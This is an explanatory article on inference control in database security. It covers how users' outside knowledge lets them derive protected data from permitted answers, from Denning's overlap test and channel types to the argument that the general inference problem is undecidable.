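# Unknown Outside Knowledge and the Limits of Inference Control

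## Inference control and the knowledge users bring from outside

Inference control is the part of database security that tries to stop authorized users from deriving protected information from information they are allowed to see. These users ask permitted questions, get correct answers, and reason from them. Researchers first encountered the problem in statistical databases such as a census, where the public may see totals but not any one person's record. From the early 1980s they encountered it again in military systems that store secret and unclassified data together. In both settings, what a user can work out from an answer depends partly on what that user already knew. Outside knowledge is the usual term for everything a user knows or can find out that did not come from the protected system. Statisticians call it auxiliary information or background knowledge.

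### Why access control is not enough

A multilevel database stores data at different levels of secrecy and serves users with different levels of trust. The US military scheme has four main levels: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Each item has a classification, each user has a clearance, and the system releases an item only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the item's classification. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) sets out the standard version of these rules, the Bell–LaPadula model, as "no read-up" and "no write-down". Users cannot read objects above their own level, and they cannot write to objects below it because that might expose secrets to people without clearance. For most purposes only one boundary matters, so the literature calls the data a given user may see LOW and the rest HIGH.

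A system can enforce these rules perfectly and still leak a secret, because access control governs who may read which item, not what they can infer from the items they read. Sushil Jajodia noted, in a survey that Burns (1993) collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, that even a database that meets every requirement of A1, the top grade in the US Defense Department's security criteria, does not stop all such leaks. Inference differs from a covert channel, in which a program with access to HIGH data signals it to an accomplice at LOW, because inference needs no accomplice. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, a 1996 report for the US National Computer Security Center, add that a user can infer a HIGH fact just as well if it was never in the database.

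### A worked example

Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, describe a company that pays all employees of the same rank the same salary. Rank is LOW and salary is HIGH. With invented names and figures, the table might look like this:

| Employee | Rank (LOW) | Salary (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | 4 | 62,000 |
| Bello | 4 | 62,000 |
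| Cruz | 6 | 81,000 |

Ames asks for Bello's rank. The system checks Ames's clearance, finds that rank is LOW, and answers "4". Ames is also at rank 4, knows the company's pay rule, and knows from a payslip that rank 4 earns 62,000. So Bello earns 62,000. The database has not released a salary to anyone. (Ames is no wiser about Cruz, because the payslip covers only rank 4.)

This inference uses two pieces of knowledge, the rule that rank determines salary and the actual salary for a given rank. Database theorists call the rule a functional dependency and write it as RANK → SALARY. Su and Ozsoyoglu point out that the rule alone does not reveal the secret.

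Suppose Diaz, an outside auditor with the same clearance as Ames, sends the same query and gets the same "4". Diaz knows the rule but nobody's pay, so Bello's salary stays secret. Diaz could at most ask for Ames's rank too and conclude that Ames and Bello earn the same amount. A user who had never heard of the rule would learn nothing about pay from the answer. The system's log shows the same query and answer for all three users, although only Ames has learned Bello's salary.

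A designer who anticipates this can raise the classification of rank to HIGH. That closes the channel, but it also hides ranks from users without HIGH clearance who have a legitimate use for them. Ashby and colleagues observe that the extreme version of this approach is a database in which everything is HIGH and every user has a HIGH clearance. Unauthorized inference is then impossible because every user is allowed to see everything.

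### VISIBLE, INVISIBLE and KNOWN

The simplest formal statement of the problem comes from a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, which Ashby and colleagues summarize. Pick a user, and divide the database into a VISIBLE set, which that user may access, and an INVISIBLE set, which the user may not. Let KNOWN be the set of data elements that the user knows, whether from earlier queries or from some external source. There is an inference problem exactly when the second and third sets overlap:

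$$\text{INVISIBLE} \cap \text{KNOWN} \neq \emptyset$$

For Diaz, the query adds Bello's rank to KNOWN. Rank is VISIBLE, so KNOWN and INVISIBLE still do not overlap. For Ames, the query adds Bello's rank and also Bello's salary, which is INVISIBLE but which Ames can infer from the rank in one step. Applied strictly, the test flags Ames even before the query, because Ames knows their own salary and may not read the salary column. That overlap is harmless in itself, but Ames uses the same knowledge to infer Bello's salary.

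The pay rule does not appear in any of the three sets because they contain only data elements, and a user applies the rule to infer some elements from others. To predict how KNOWN will grow, a controller would therefore need to know the user's rules as well as the user's facts.

Denning's test had a forerunner. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, counted a database as compromised when a user's KNOWN set meets an UNKNOWN set of elements that the user is not permitted to know. Their example concerns nine political contributors. Users may ask only for the total given by everyone who shares some attribute, such as an industry or a region. The sugar industry consists of contributors 4, 5 and 6, and the northeast of contributors 1, 4 and 5. Subtracting one total from the other cancels the two contributors they share:

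$$C_6 = \text{sugar} - \text{northeast} + C_1$$

The sugar total is 120,000 and the northeast total is 90,000. A user who happens to know that contributor 1 gave 60,000 can conclude that contributor 6 gave 90,000.

A user could solve for every contribution without outside knowledge by collecting all twelve permitted totals. Knowing one gift in advance reduces the work to two queries. Outside knowledge can therefore matter even when the stored data would be enough, because it makes an attack shorter and harder to notice.

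A database can log its answers and use the log to reconstruct the part of KNOWN that those answers supplied. It has no record of the rest, which users learned elsewhere. This is one reason Ashby and colleagues give for concluding that a general solution is not possible.

### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

An inference channel is a route from LOW information to some or all of a piece of HIGH information. In another paper in the Burns volume, Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of the research institute SRI International sorted channels into types by how close a user can get to the HIGH information from the LOW data.

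A deductive channel exists when the LOW data in the database are enough for a formal proof of the HIGH data. Su and Ozsoyoglu give the case of a university that shows course grades and hides the grade-point average. If the database also stores the averaging formula where users can see it, anyone who can read the grades can compute the average, and outside knowledge plays no part. (Even for this type there is a separate difficulty: once the rules are rich enough, an algorithm can confirm a channel that exists but may run forever when there is none.)

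In an abductive channel, the stored data alone do not prove a HIGH fact, but they would if the user also knew some further LOW fact. Abduction means reasoning backward from a conclusion to the assumptions that would support it. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's example starts from a sound design. One LOW table lists employees by name and address, another LOW table lists salaries under unrelated record numbers, and a HIGH table links each record to an employee. LOW users can see all the names and salaries but cannot match them.

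Then someone adds each employee's start date to the salary table, which seems reasonable because start dates are not sensitive. But a user who remembers when a colleague joined can now look up that date. If only one or two people started that day, the user learns the colleague's salary or narrows it to two possibilities. It is plausible that a user knows the date and that few employees share it, so the design fails. Moving start dates to the employee table fixes the problem.

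The rank example is also abductive, and the missing fact is Ames's payslip. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel thought that most real channels depend in this way on knowledge that an ordinary user could be expected to contribute.

A probabilistic channel exists when the likelihood of an unauthorized inference exceeds a limit the data's owner has set. Suppose an aircraft's destination is HIGH while its range, payload and departure airfield are LOW. Together the LOW facts narrow the list of possible destinations, and knowing which airfields can handle that type of aircraft narrows it further. The user ends up with a short list instead of an answer, and Denning's overlap test cannot represent that result.

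Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a measure for such cases, based on information theory. Write H(y) for a user's uncertainty about a HIGH item y, and H<sub>x</sub>(y) for the uncertainty that remains once the user has seen x. The measure is the share of the uncertainty that x removes:

$$\text{INFER}(x \rightarrow y) = \frac{H(y) - H_x(y)}{H(y)}$$

The measure runs from 0, when x gives no information about y, to 1, when x determines y. If sixteen airports are equally likely, the uncertainty is 4 bits. If the LOW data narrow the list to four, 2 bits remain and the measure is 0.5. The owner must decide whether 0.5 is tolerable.

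The measure doesn't account for how hard an inference is to carry out, which its inventors illustrated with encryption. An encrypted message nearly always determines the original, because one could in principle try every key, so the measure equals 1 even when nobody can read the message in practice. Calculating the measure also requires a value for H<sub>x</sub>(y), which Denning and Morgenstern conceded is difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain.

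Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's version of the probabilistic channel adds a second uncertainty, which is whether the user knows the missing fact. A channel may pose little risk because hardly anyone knows that fact, or because those who know it can infer little from it. With a single risk figure, the owner may not be able to tell which reason applies.

### What users reason from, and the closed-world assumption

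Denning and many later researchers limited the problem by adopting a closed-world assumption, under which the database represents both the premises and the conclusion of an inference. Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that can contribute to an inference, and the assumption covers the first seven.

| Kind of information | Example | Closed-world assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: names of tables and columns | A column headed "Target Platform" suggests that some projects have one | Covered |
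| Constraints and other metadata | A visible rule A + B < 20 and a visible A of 15 put the hidden B below 5 | Covered |
| Stored values | Course grades yield a grade-point average | Covered |
| Statistics computed from the data | Industry and regional totals yield one contributor's gift | Covered |
| Other derived data | Flight leads to pilot, pilot to unit, and unit to type of mission | Covered |
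| Existence or absence of data | One flight has no cargo listed | Covered |
| Data that disappear or change over time | A record drops out of LOW view after an upgrade to HIGH | Covered |
| Meaning of the data, known in the field but not stored | Every warship on a mission carries the same weapons | Left out |
| Specialized knowledge of the field | The fighting capability of each type of army unit | Left out |
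| Common knowledge | The date a colleague joined the company | Left out |
| Common sense | A plane full of weapons is probably not on a relief flight | Left out |

Jajodia wrote that the biggest problem in the field is that nobody can determine precisely what a user "knows", but argued that the closed-world assumption at least makes the search for channels manageable. An analyst can systematically go through a schema, its constraints and its contents, but not users' common-sense knowledge.

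Under the closed-world assumption, an analysis can pass a design that anyone with ordinary office knowledge could defeat. In the salary table with start dates, nothing in the database connects a name to a start date, so the analysis finds no channel, even though coworkers may know when someone started. Ashby and colleagues accept that real adversaries will make significant use of the kinds of information the assumption leaves out.

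Defences aimed at the covered kinds can fail for the same reason. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper from *Cryptologic Quarterly* that the US National Security Agency released in 2011, deals with the missing-cargo problem. A gap in the record may make an uncleared user curious, so the database fills it with a plausible falsehood, such as that the plane carries food when it really carries weapons. But the paper warns that a user with enough world knowledge may find the story implausible, and nothing stored in the database would show which users those are.

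Language models can supply the kinds of knowledge in the table that the assumption leaves out. Developers train a language model on very large bodies of text, and it answers questions using what it learned in training and any text the user gives it. Because the training text includes reference works, technical manuals, news and everyday conversation, the model has a good deal of specialized knowledge, common knowledge and common sense before anyone shows it a record. Diaz, who could not turn a rank into a salary, might be able to do so with a model whose training text included the company's pay scale.

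## The argument that no controller can know what users know

Complete inference control would block every inference channel for every user, whatever that user knows. Between 1984 and 1996 database security researchers came to regard it as out of reach, for reasons that add up to this argument:

1. What a user can infer from a release depends on the released data together with the user's outside knowledge.
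2. Outside knowledge differs from user to user and keeps growing, and nobody can list all of it.
3. A controller can check a release only against modelled knowledge, which is the part of outside knowledge that someone has written down for it.
4. So a controller cannot certify that a release is safe for every user.

The steps come from several works, and the earliest of these was optimistic.

### From "expert" users to a general verdict

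Most early research on inference dealt with people who extract individual records from totals and averages. In a 1984 Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory report, *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, Lipton and Wong worried about "expert" users, who already know something about the population. In one of their examples, Pine Bluff, Arkansas, has won the National Bowling Conference 25 times in 30 years. A user who knows this infers, without seeing any medical records, that an abnormally large share of the town has had shoulder surgery.

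Lipton and Wong's remedy was to find such correlations first and suppress data accordingly. In a personnel file, for example, name, social security number, type of dwelling and salary might be secret. The security manager studies similar populations and finds that a person's car predicts salary well, and much better than occupation, the "intuitively obvious" predictor. So the manager withholds cars and releases occupations. Being single predicts living in an apartment, so the manager also blanks out "single" wherever it occurs. But users know from ordinary life that people are single, married, divorced or widowed, so a user who never sees "single" can guess what many of the blanks mean. The manager therefore has to blank out the rarest remaining value as well.

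This procedure works only if the security manager knows every dependency in the data, as Lipton and Wong acknowledged. They advised managers to become experts on the population and to monitor particular users' outside knowledge of it. They thought managers with enough awareness could "effectively nullify" the threat, but later authors doubted that anyone could be that aware.

In 1987 Matthew Morgenstern, who had devised the INFER measure with Denning, introduced the sphere of influence. As Ashby and colleagues describe it, an analyst chooses a core of data, relationships and constraints, and the sphere is everything that follows from that core. Morgenstern meant it to model how a user's knowledge of an application leads to further inferences, so the core has to include that knowledge. If the core holds Bello's rank and the company's pay rule, the sphere contains the fact that Bello earns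 the same as anyone else at rank 4. If the core also holds Ames's payslip, the sphere contains Bello's salary too. Ashby and colleagues cite Morgenstern's 1988 paper for the view that eliminating inferences is difficult and perhaps impossible, because people combine what they have already learned in inventive ways.

Bhavani Thuraisingham, then at Honeywell, made outside knowledge part of the access policy in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* (1987). Under this policy, a user may read an object only if their clearance is high enough and they would not gain any new unauthorized information by combining the object with what they have already read and with "the knowledge that it has gleaned from the outside world".

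By the 1990s, specialists were stating the pessimistic conclusion in passing. In the 1992 conference proceedings of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP), Leonard Binns of the US Department of Defense, who also wrote the paper on cover stories, called the general inference problem unsolvable. Binns gave no proof there, and recommended defining and solving one class of inference at a time. Ashby and colleagues cite a 1994 research agenda by Binns to support their conclusion that a general solution is impossible "given the inability to account for external knowledge and human reasoning". They similarly advised setting bounds on the problem and looking for partial solutions.

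### The same release, read by different users

The claim that inference depends on outside knowledge is easy to check with numbers. Lipton and Wong give a database of four people whose salaries are secret:

| Employee | Sex | Profession | Salary (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton | F | Electrical engineer | 36 |
| Jones | M | Programmer | 20 |
| Rankin | M | Electrical engineer | 18 |
| Smith | F | Programmer | 26 |

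The system releases three statistics: all salaries sum to 100, the men average 19, and the programmers average 23. Write *j* for Jones's salary. The men's average makes Rankin's salary 38 − *j*, and the programmers' average makes Smith's 46 − *j*. Subtracting all three from the total leaves Dalton's:

$$100 - j - (38 - j) - (46 - j) = 16 + j$$

Nobody earns less than zero, so *j* lies between 0 and 38, and Dalton earns between 16 and 54. This range is Lipton and Wong's result, and an outsider cannot narrow it. Jones knows that *j* is 20 and can work out that Dalton earns 36. Rankin and Smith can each reach the same figure from their own pay.

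Denning and Morgenstern's INFER measure, the share of a user's uncertainty about a secret that a release removes, also varies from user to user. Suppose that before the release each unknown salary is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. Uncertainty about Dalton's pay is then log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. After the release, the outsider is left with 39 possible values, or 5.29 bits of uncertainty, so the measure is 0.20. Jones has no uncertainty left, so the measure is 1. To make this dependence on the user explicit, each uncertainty in the formula needs a subscript *K* for what the user already knows.

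This helps to explain why Denning and Morgenstern thought the conditional uncertainty so hard to determine. It has a separate value for each user, and the database holds only part of the information needed to calculate it. Thuraisingham objected instead that uncertainty lacked a suitable formalization, and turned to logic, where a secret either follows from a set of statements or does not. But a logical test ignores partial disclosure unless someone has classified the partial information in advance. The outsider's range of 16 to 54 would count as a violation only if the range itself were classified HIGH.

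Deductive channels are an exception to the first premise, because a controller can in principle find one without knowing anything about its users. If it finds none, it still cannot rule out inferences by users who already know a missing fact.

### Why a list of users' knowledge stays incomplete

A list of what users know can be accurate on the day of a release and become incomplete later. Suppose Ames once asked for Cruz's rank and got the answer "6", which was harmless because Ames had never seen a rank 6 salary. A year later the company promotes Ames to rank 6. Ames's first payslip at that rank shows 81,000, so Ames can infer that Cruz earns 81,000 too. The system approved the answer correctly given what Ames knew then, but it cannot take the answer back.

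Much of what users know is private or too ordinary for anyone to write down. Some of it consists of rules, and Lipton and Wong's personnel file shows that designers are not good at guessing which rules hold. The obvious link between occupation and salary was weak, but the link with cars was strong. A user who has worked with such people for years may know this before the security manager does. The manager could ask users what they know, but asking "Do you remember when Bello joined?" also reveals which fact matters.

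Designers also cannot keep a well-known rule from users by classifying it. Ashby and colleagues point out that users have implicit constraints, such as a pay rule everyone in the company understands, whether or not the database lets them see the rule. Designers therefore have to protect the data the rule applies to.

Users can also pool what they know. LOCK Data Views, a project that Ashby and colleagues describe, keeps a history of the files LOW users have accessed and raises classifications when the accumulated access becomes dangerous. They still consider collusion, in which each user retrieves part of the information, a difficult threat that auditing does not address. A history of database access also does not record what colleagues tell one another in conversation.

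The premise that nobody can list all outside knowledge is an empirical judgment about large systems with many users, and no one has proved it. In a company of four, a manager might well write down everything relevant that the others know about Dalton's pay. Lipton and Wong themselves thought that most users of large statistical systems lack extensive prior knowledge of individuals. But certifying that a system is safe requires a complete list, and there is no test for completeness. If a manager forgets that coworkers remember start dates, nothing on the list will reveal the omission.

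### What a controller checks

Thuraisingham's formal version of the 1987 policy shows how modelled knowledge takes the place of the real thing. For each security level L there is an environment E(L), which consists of all the responses that a user at that level may know. The system may release a response R at level L only if nothing that follows from R and E(L) together has a classification above L:

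$$\text{CLASSIFICATION}(\text{INFER}(R, E(L))) \leq L$$

The policy as stated in words covered knowledge from the outside world, but E(L) contains only responses from the database. The proposed implementation reintroduces outside knowledge as "real-world information", which someone has to enter in a rule base as logical formulas, alongside the security constraints. An inference engine then works out what follows, so the check can be no better than those entries.

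The research organization MITRE built a prototype along these lines by adding a constraint processor and a knowledge base to Hewlett-Packard's Allbase database. According to Ashby and colleagues, the processor uses the security constraints, the rows the user has already fetched, and external knowledge when it modifies a query or cleans up a response.

Query modification can itself reveal secrets when the rule base is missing an entry. In Thuraisingham's illustration, the names of employees who earn more than 50,000 are secret. When an uncleared user asks for all names, the system changes the query to ask only for employees who earn 50,000 or less. The response contains no secret name. But suppose the user has a staff directory and has heard why some names are left out. The user can then compare the two lists and find exactly the names the constraint was meant to protect. An engine could catch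 this if its rule base included the directory, but would otherwise approve the response.

Even a perfect list of facts would not be enough, because the controller also has to anticipate how users reason. Ashby and colleagues take a list of seven inference strategies from MITRE's 1990 overview of its controller:

- deduction, including non-classical kinds such as probabilistic and default reasoning
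- induction, or forming a hypothesis from observed examples
- analogy, where a user infers properties of one thing from those of a similar thing
- heuristics, or rules of thumb
- semantic association, where a user links two entities because of what they know about each
- inferred existence, as when "John lives in Boston" implies that there is someone called John
- statistical inference about an individual from figures for groups

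Thuraisingham's 1987 test detects a violation only when a chain of logical steps leads to the secret. An analyst who thinks "this project is staffed like the last missile project, so it is probably a missile project" is reasoning by analogy, and the test would miss that inference unless someone had written the comparison down as a rule.

Thomas Hinke and Harry Delugach of the University of Alabama in Huntsville wrote in the IFIP proceedings that when a tool finds no inference, there may be none, the tool may need more time, or a better tool might find one. They regarded detection as an imperfect aid for a security officer. In the same volume, Binns concluded that the more world knowledge a tool has, the more inconsistencies in classification it can find.

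### Assuming that users know everything public

A defender doesn't need an exact list of what users know if an overestimate will do. One natural choice is to assume that every user knows everything public. In *Web-Based Inference Detection* (2007), Staddon, Golle and Zimny took a step toward this by proposing tools that check a planned release against the Web.

Over-estimating is safe when inference is monotone, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Ordinary logical deduction has this property. Write R for the released data, K for what a user actually knows, K⁺ for what the defender assumes the user knows, and Cn for everything that follows from a set of statements. Then:

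$$K \subseteq K^{+} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Cn}(R \cup K) \subseteq \text{Cn}(R \cup K^{+})$$

If the secret is missing from the larger set of conclusions, it is missing from the smaller one too. A single check therefore covers every user whose knowledge lies within K⁺. This is the best reply to the argument as stated above, because the defender needs only an upper bound on what users know, not a list of what each one knows.

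K⁺ has to cover everything users know, though, and users can know facts that are not public, such as what is on Ames's payslip or a start date that a coworker remembers. To cover such facts, the defender has to add private knowledge to K⁺, and each addition can mean withholding more data.

The four salaries show how quickly the company must withhold more statistics as it guards against more outside knowledge. An outsider can see all three statistics without learning Dalton's exact pay. To protect it from any one coworker, the company can publish the two averages or the total, but not the total with either average. For example, Smith could use the total and the men's average to work out that Dalton and Smith earn 62 between them, then subtract Smith's own salary. To protect everyone's pay, the company can publish only the total, because each average covers two people and either could subtract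 their own salary to find the other's. Suppose the company then makes one upper bound for all of Dalton's coworkers. It contains the salaries of Jones, Rankin and Smith, which together with the total give Dalton's. The company therefore can't publish the total either, even though no coworker acting alone could have used it to find Dalton's pay. Withholding it does protect Dalton's pay if all three coworkers compare payslips.

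Lipton and Wong called this false suppression, the withholding of harmless data to protect something else. Minimizing it is hard even when the designer knows all the relevant rules. Ashby and colleagues report Su's proof that it is NP-complete to classify data so that as much as possible stays available while every known dependency is respected. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of such a problem. Ashby and colleagues also note that some data cannot be withheld because they are already public or the law requires their release. Binns noted that raising the classification of one item may open apparently new channels elsewhere.

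Taken to its limit, over-estimation forbids every informative release. Let *r* be any fact the user does not yet know and *s* any unrelated secret. Suppose the user has learned only that if *r* is true, then *s* is true. That does not reveal *s* by itself, but once the system releases *r*, the user can conclude *s*. Even a trivial fact can have this effect. If a friend in payroll has told the user, "If the canteen opens at eight, Bello earns 62,000," then releasing the fact that the canteen opens at eight reveals Bello's salary. Few users have such knowledge, but a defender who promises safety whatever users know has to allow for it. K⁺ must therefore exclude some possible knowledge, and choosing what to exclude is again a judgment about what users know.

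Withholding data may still protect a secret even when a generous K⁺ contains it, because the defender has only assumed that users know the secret. Thuraisingham's policy seems to make withholding unnecessary in this case, since its second condition forbids only *new* unauthorized information. But many users may not know the secret, and others may only suspect it. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a yes-or-no secret still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and an official answer removes all of it. A newspaper story about a ship's destination and the navy's own record of it are worth different amounts to an adversary, even when they agree.

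### Where knowing more means concluding less

The guarantee for over-estimates fails when users reason by default, that is, when they accept a conclusion unless they have reason to doubt it. Suppose the system must hide the fact that a certain flight carries weapons, but reveals that the flight left from a certain depot. Most users assume that a flight from that depot carries weapons unless something suggests otherwise, so they correctly conclude that this one does. A better-informed user also knows that the depot began storing relief food last month, and so suspends judgment. If the defender models only the better-informed user, the check detects no disclosure, even though everyone else has guessed the secret.

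In probabilistic reasoning, too, a further true fact can make a true conclusion look less likely. To be safe, the defender would have to test every combination of the facts in K⁺ that a user might have. With 40 facts, there are more than a trillion combinations. The defender could instead treat a secret as disclosed if any combination makes it seem likely, but would then have to hide still more harmless data.

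A conclusion reached by default is often only a guess, and an owner who cares only about proof can ignore it and keep the monotone guarantee. But military and commercial adversaries act on good guesses, and Ashby and colleagues list default and heuristic reasoning among the methods people use to draw unauthorized inferences.

### Working backward from a named secret

The defender can also shrink the problem by starting from the secret and modeling only the knowledge that bears on it. Morgenstern's analysis of inference channels worked backward in this way, from a HIGH item to the lower-level data that contribute to it. For Bello's salary, it would lead to Bello's rank, the pay rule and the pay of anyone at rank 4. The defender can then ask whether any LOW user is likely to know a rank 4 salary. This is easy to answer, since everyone at rank 4 knows one, whereas the defender could never finish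 listing everything Ames knows.

Hinke and Delugach built their model, AERIE, around this idea. In their paper in the IFIP proceedings, a security officer first names the inferences to prevent, and a tool would then search for ways to reach them. One example concerns a secret construction project. The search begins with activities that make up construction, such as digging, carrying and pushing. The database mentions none of them. But the tool's knowledge of the field includes the facts that people dig with a bucket and carry or push with a loader, and that a backhoe has both. If the database shows an order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, the tool infers a construction project at Bridgeport. (A dealer might order a backhoe too, so the conclusion is really a well-founded guess.)

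The method saves a great deal of work, since nobody has to describe users' knowledge of cooking or football to protect a construction site. But deciding what is relevant also takes outside knowledge. A hospital trying to protect statistics on shoulder surgery would probably not think to model knowledge of bowling championships. The tool finds the route through the backhoe because someone entered the parts of a backhoe, and it would miss a route through a rise in hotel bookings if nobody had entered that construction crews stay in hotels. The officer must also have named the right secrets. The defender ends up with a better list of likely channels but no assurance that the list is complete.

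### A missing certificate and an actual leak

Under this argument, a controller cannot guarantee safety, but a particular release may still be harmless. Diaz saw the same answer as Ames and learned nobody's pay. A system might run for years without any user knowing the missing fact that would reveal one of its secrets, and its owner would be right to call it safe in practice. But the owner could not conclude this from the controller's checks, because the same checks would have passed if one user had known more.

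How much this matters depends on what the owner needs. A company that wants to make casual snooping difficult can model the ten or twenty things its staff are likely to know, block the inferences those facts allow, and accept the remaining risk. A military system whose users may include a well-informed spy is harder to protect, because the people most likely to have unusual knowledge are also the most likely to use it. Experience with ordinary users is therefore poor evidence that such a system is safe.

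The conclusion also applies only to controllers that check a release against modelled knowledge. Releasing nothing avoids the problem, as does clearing every user for everything. Less drastic methods are meant to avoid the question of what users know, such as a criterion by the database researcher Marks that uses only the two ends of a chain of reasoning. Even if a controller that relies on modelled knowledge has a complete list of it, the controller must still work out everything that follows from the list.

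## Undecidability when the outside knowledge is written down

Suppose a defender had a complete list, in a precise logical language, of the facts and rules each user knows. Before publishing a release R, the defender would need to check whether a secret *s* follows from R together with a user's knowledge K. In many logical languages this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

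A defender therefore faces two separate obstacles: not knowing what users know, and not being able to compute what follows from it. Remedies for one do little for the other. Interviewing staff may fill gaps in K, but it doesn't make its consequences easier to compute. Writing K in a simpler language can make them computable, but that language may not be able to express some of what users know.

### Closure under inference

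Computability came up early in the history of inference control. *Unwinding and Inference Control* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1984) is mainly about verifying that a system satisfies a multilevel security policy, but it also defines when a set of responses is safe. In Ashby and colleagues' summary of the definition, *x* ▷ *y* means that a user can infer *y* from *x*. Goguen and Meseguer require only that every item can be inferred from itself and that inferences chain, so that *x* ▷ *y* and *y* ▷ *z* give *x* ▷ *z*. A set is inferentially closed if everything users can infer from its members is also in the set. There is an inference problem if E(L), the set of responses available at level L, is not closed. E(LOW) is not closed once the pay rule and Ames's payslip are added, and the defender can close it by removing ranks or adding salaries.

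Goguen and Meseguer left open which rules generate the relation ▷, and mentioned first-order logic, statistical inference and knowledge-based inference as candidates. They observed that for most inference systems of interest, whether a fact follows from a set of facts is "at best semidecidable". At best, then, an algorithm can confirm any fact that follows, but it may run forever on one that doesn't.

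A proof is a finite text whose steps a computer can check, so a program can generate every possible text in order of length and test whether each one proves the secret from R and K. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If there is none, the program runs forever, and the texts it has checked so far never rule out a longer proof. The search can therefore confirm that a release is unsafe, but it cannot confirm that a release is safe, which is what a security officer wants to know.

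A time limit does not solve the problem. Suppose someone could calculate, for any R, K and *s*, a number of steps within which the search must find a proof if there is one. If the program had found no proof by then, it could stop and answer no, which would make the question decidable. So where the question is undecidable, no one can calculate such a limit, and a limit that someone picks without calculating it will miss some channels.

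The program can also search for a possible world in which everything in R and K is true and the secret is false. Finding one shows that the secret does not follow from R and K. If a finite one exists, the program can find it by trying worlds with one object, then two, then three, and so on. The officer can run this search alongside the search for a proof and wait for either to finish.

But some sets of rules hold only in infinite worlds. Suppose a user believes that every employee has a supervisor, and that nobody is their own supervisor, directly or through a chain of other people. No finite company with any employees can satisfy both rules. If a secret does not follow from rules like these, the search for a proof and the search for a finite world both run forever, because neither exists.

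### A secret that depends on whether a program stops

In 1990 Bhavani Thuraisingham, by then at MITRE, wrote the report *Recursion Theoretic Properties of the Inference Problem*. Recursion theory is the study of what algorithms can and cannot compute. Thuraisingham later stated in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* that this work had shown the general inference problem to be unsolvable. She and others then developed methods for particular types of inference, including the MITRE controller. The National Science Foundation (2004) gave a similar account when it funded a small project that treated the privacy problem as a form of the inference problem. Because earlier work had shown the problem to be unsolvable in general, the investigators would study its computational complexity instead.

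Neither text gives the proof. The following standard construction illustrates how such a result can arise, but it is not a reconstruction of Thuraisingham's argument.

A two-counter machine has two counters, each holding a whole number, and a numbered list of instructions. One kind of instruction adds 1 to a counter and goes to another instruction. The other kind tests whether a counter is zero. If it is, the machine goes to one instruction, and if not, the machine subtracts 1 from that counter and goes to a different one. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation a computer can, given a suitable coding of the data.

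Now write the machine's steps as rules that a user knows. Let At(*q*, *x*, *y*) mean that the machine reaches instruction *q* with *x* and *y* in its counters. If instruction *q* adds 1 to the first counter and goes to *r*, the rule is:

$$\text{At}(q, x, y) \rightarrow \text{At}(r, x+1, y)$$

If instruction *q* tests the first counter, it needs two rules, one for each outcome:

$$\text{At}(q, 0, y) \rightarrow \text{At}(r, 0, y) \qquad \text{At}(q, x+1, y) \rightarrow \text{At}(t, x, y)$$

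Instructions for the second counter work the same way. The last rule connects the machine to the secret. Someone in payroll has told the user that if the machine ever stops, Bello earns 62,000:

$$\text{At}(\text{stop}, x, y) \rightarrow \text{Bello earns } 62{,}000$$

The system then releases one harmless fact, At(1, 0, 0), which means that the machine starts at instruction 1 with both counters at zero.

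Bello's salary follows exactly when the machine stops. If the machine stops, the user can apply one rule for each step it takes and arrive at the salary. If the machine never stops, the salary does not follow, because every rule also holds in a world where Bello earns some other amount. In that world, At is true of exactly those situations the machine passes through, and the last rule never applies because the machine never reaches "stop".

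An algorithm that always judged such releases correctly would therefore determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

The defender in this example lacks no information. K consists of a few dozen rules and the release is a single fact. Even so, a correct verdict may require deep mathematics. Suppose the machine searches for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ with *n* greater than 2. The release is safe, but to establish that, a controller would have to establish Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians tried to prove for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1994. (Wiles's success also shows that individual cases can be within reach. Turing's result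 rules out a single method that settles all of them.)

The construction depends on rules that apply again to their own conclusions, so a chain of inferences can have any length. Coworkers arguably don't reason like counter machines, and Ames's inference took one step. If a defender worries only about chains of up to twenty steps, the question becomes decidable, because every such chain can in principle be checked. But someone has to decide how far users will reason, and a user with a computer can follow much longer chains than one working by hand.

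### Employees, computers and rooms

Ordinary database features can also make inference undecidable, even when nobody has deliberately written a machine into the rules. *An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (Ishihara, Morita and colleagues, 2006) studies object-oriented databases, which store objects, such as an employee or a room, in classes. Users get data by calling methods on the objects, and an administrator decides which methods a user may call on which classes.

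In their example, the method *computer* returns the computer an employee uses, and *location* returns the room a computer stands in. A third method, *office*, returns an employee's room and has this definition:

$$\text{office}(x) = \text{location}(\text{computer}(x))$$

The physical layout of the network is top secret, so one user may call *computer* and *office* but not *location*. The user asks for John's computer and gets "mars", then asks for John's office and gets "A626". Because the user knows how *office* works, they can conclude that mars is in room A626.

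Suppose instead that the user may call *location* and *office*, and *computer* is secret. The user learns that mars is in A626 and that John's office is A626. This does not prove that John uses mars, because another computer, neptune, might be in the same room. A user who knew that the room holds only one computer could conclude that he does. Ishihara and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the system hides from users which objects exist. That is an assumption about outside knowledge, and it may not hold for anyone who has been inside room A626.

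In this model, the user knows the results of all permitted calls and the definitions of all permitted methods. The user reasons with four rules about equality: everything equals itself; if a equals b, then b equals a; if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c; and equals can replace equals inside a call. A query is secure if the user could not infer its result for any object in any possible database.

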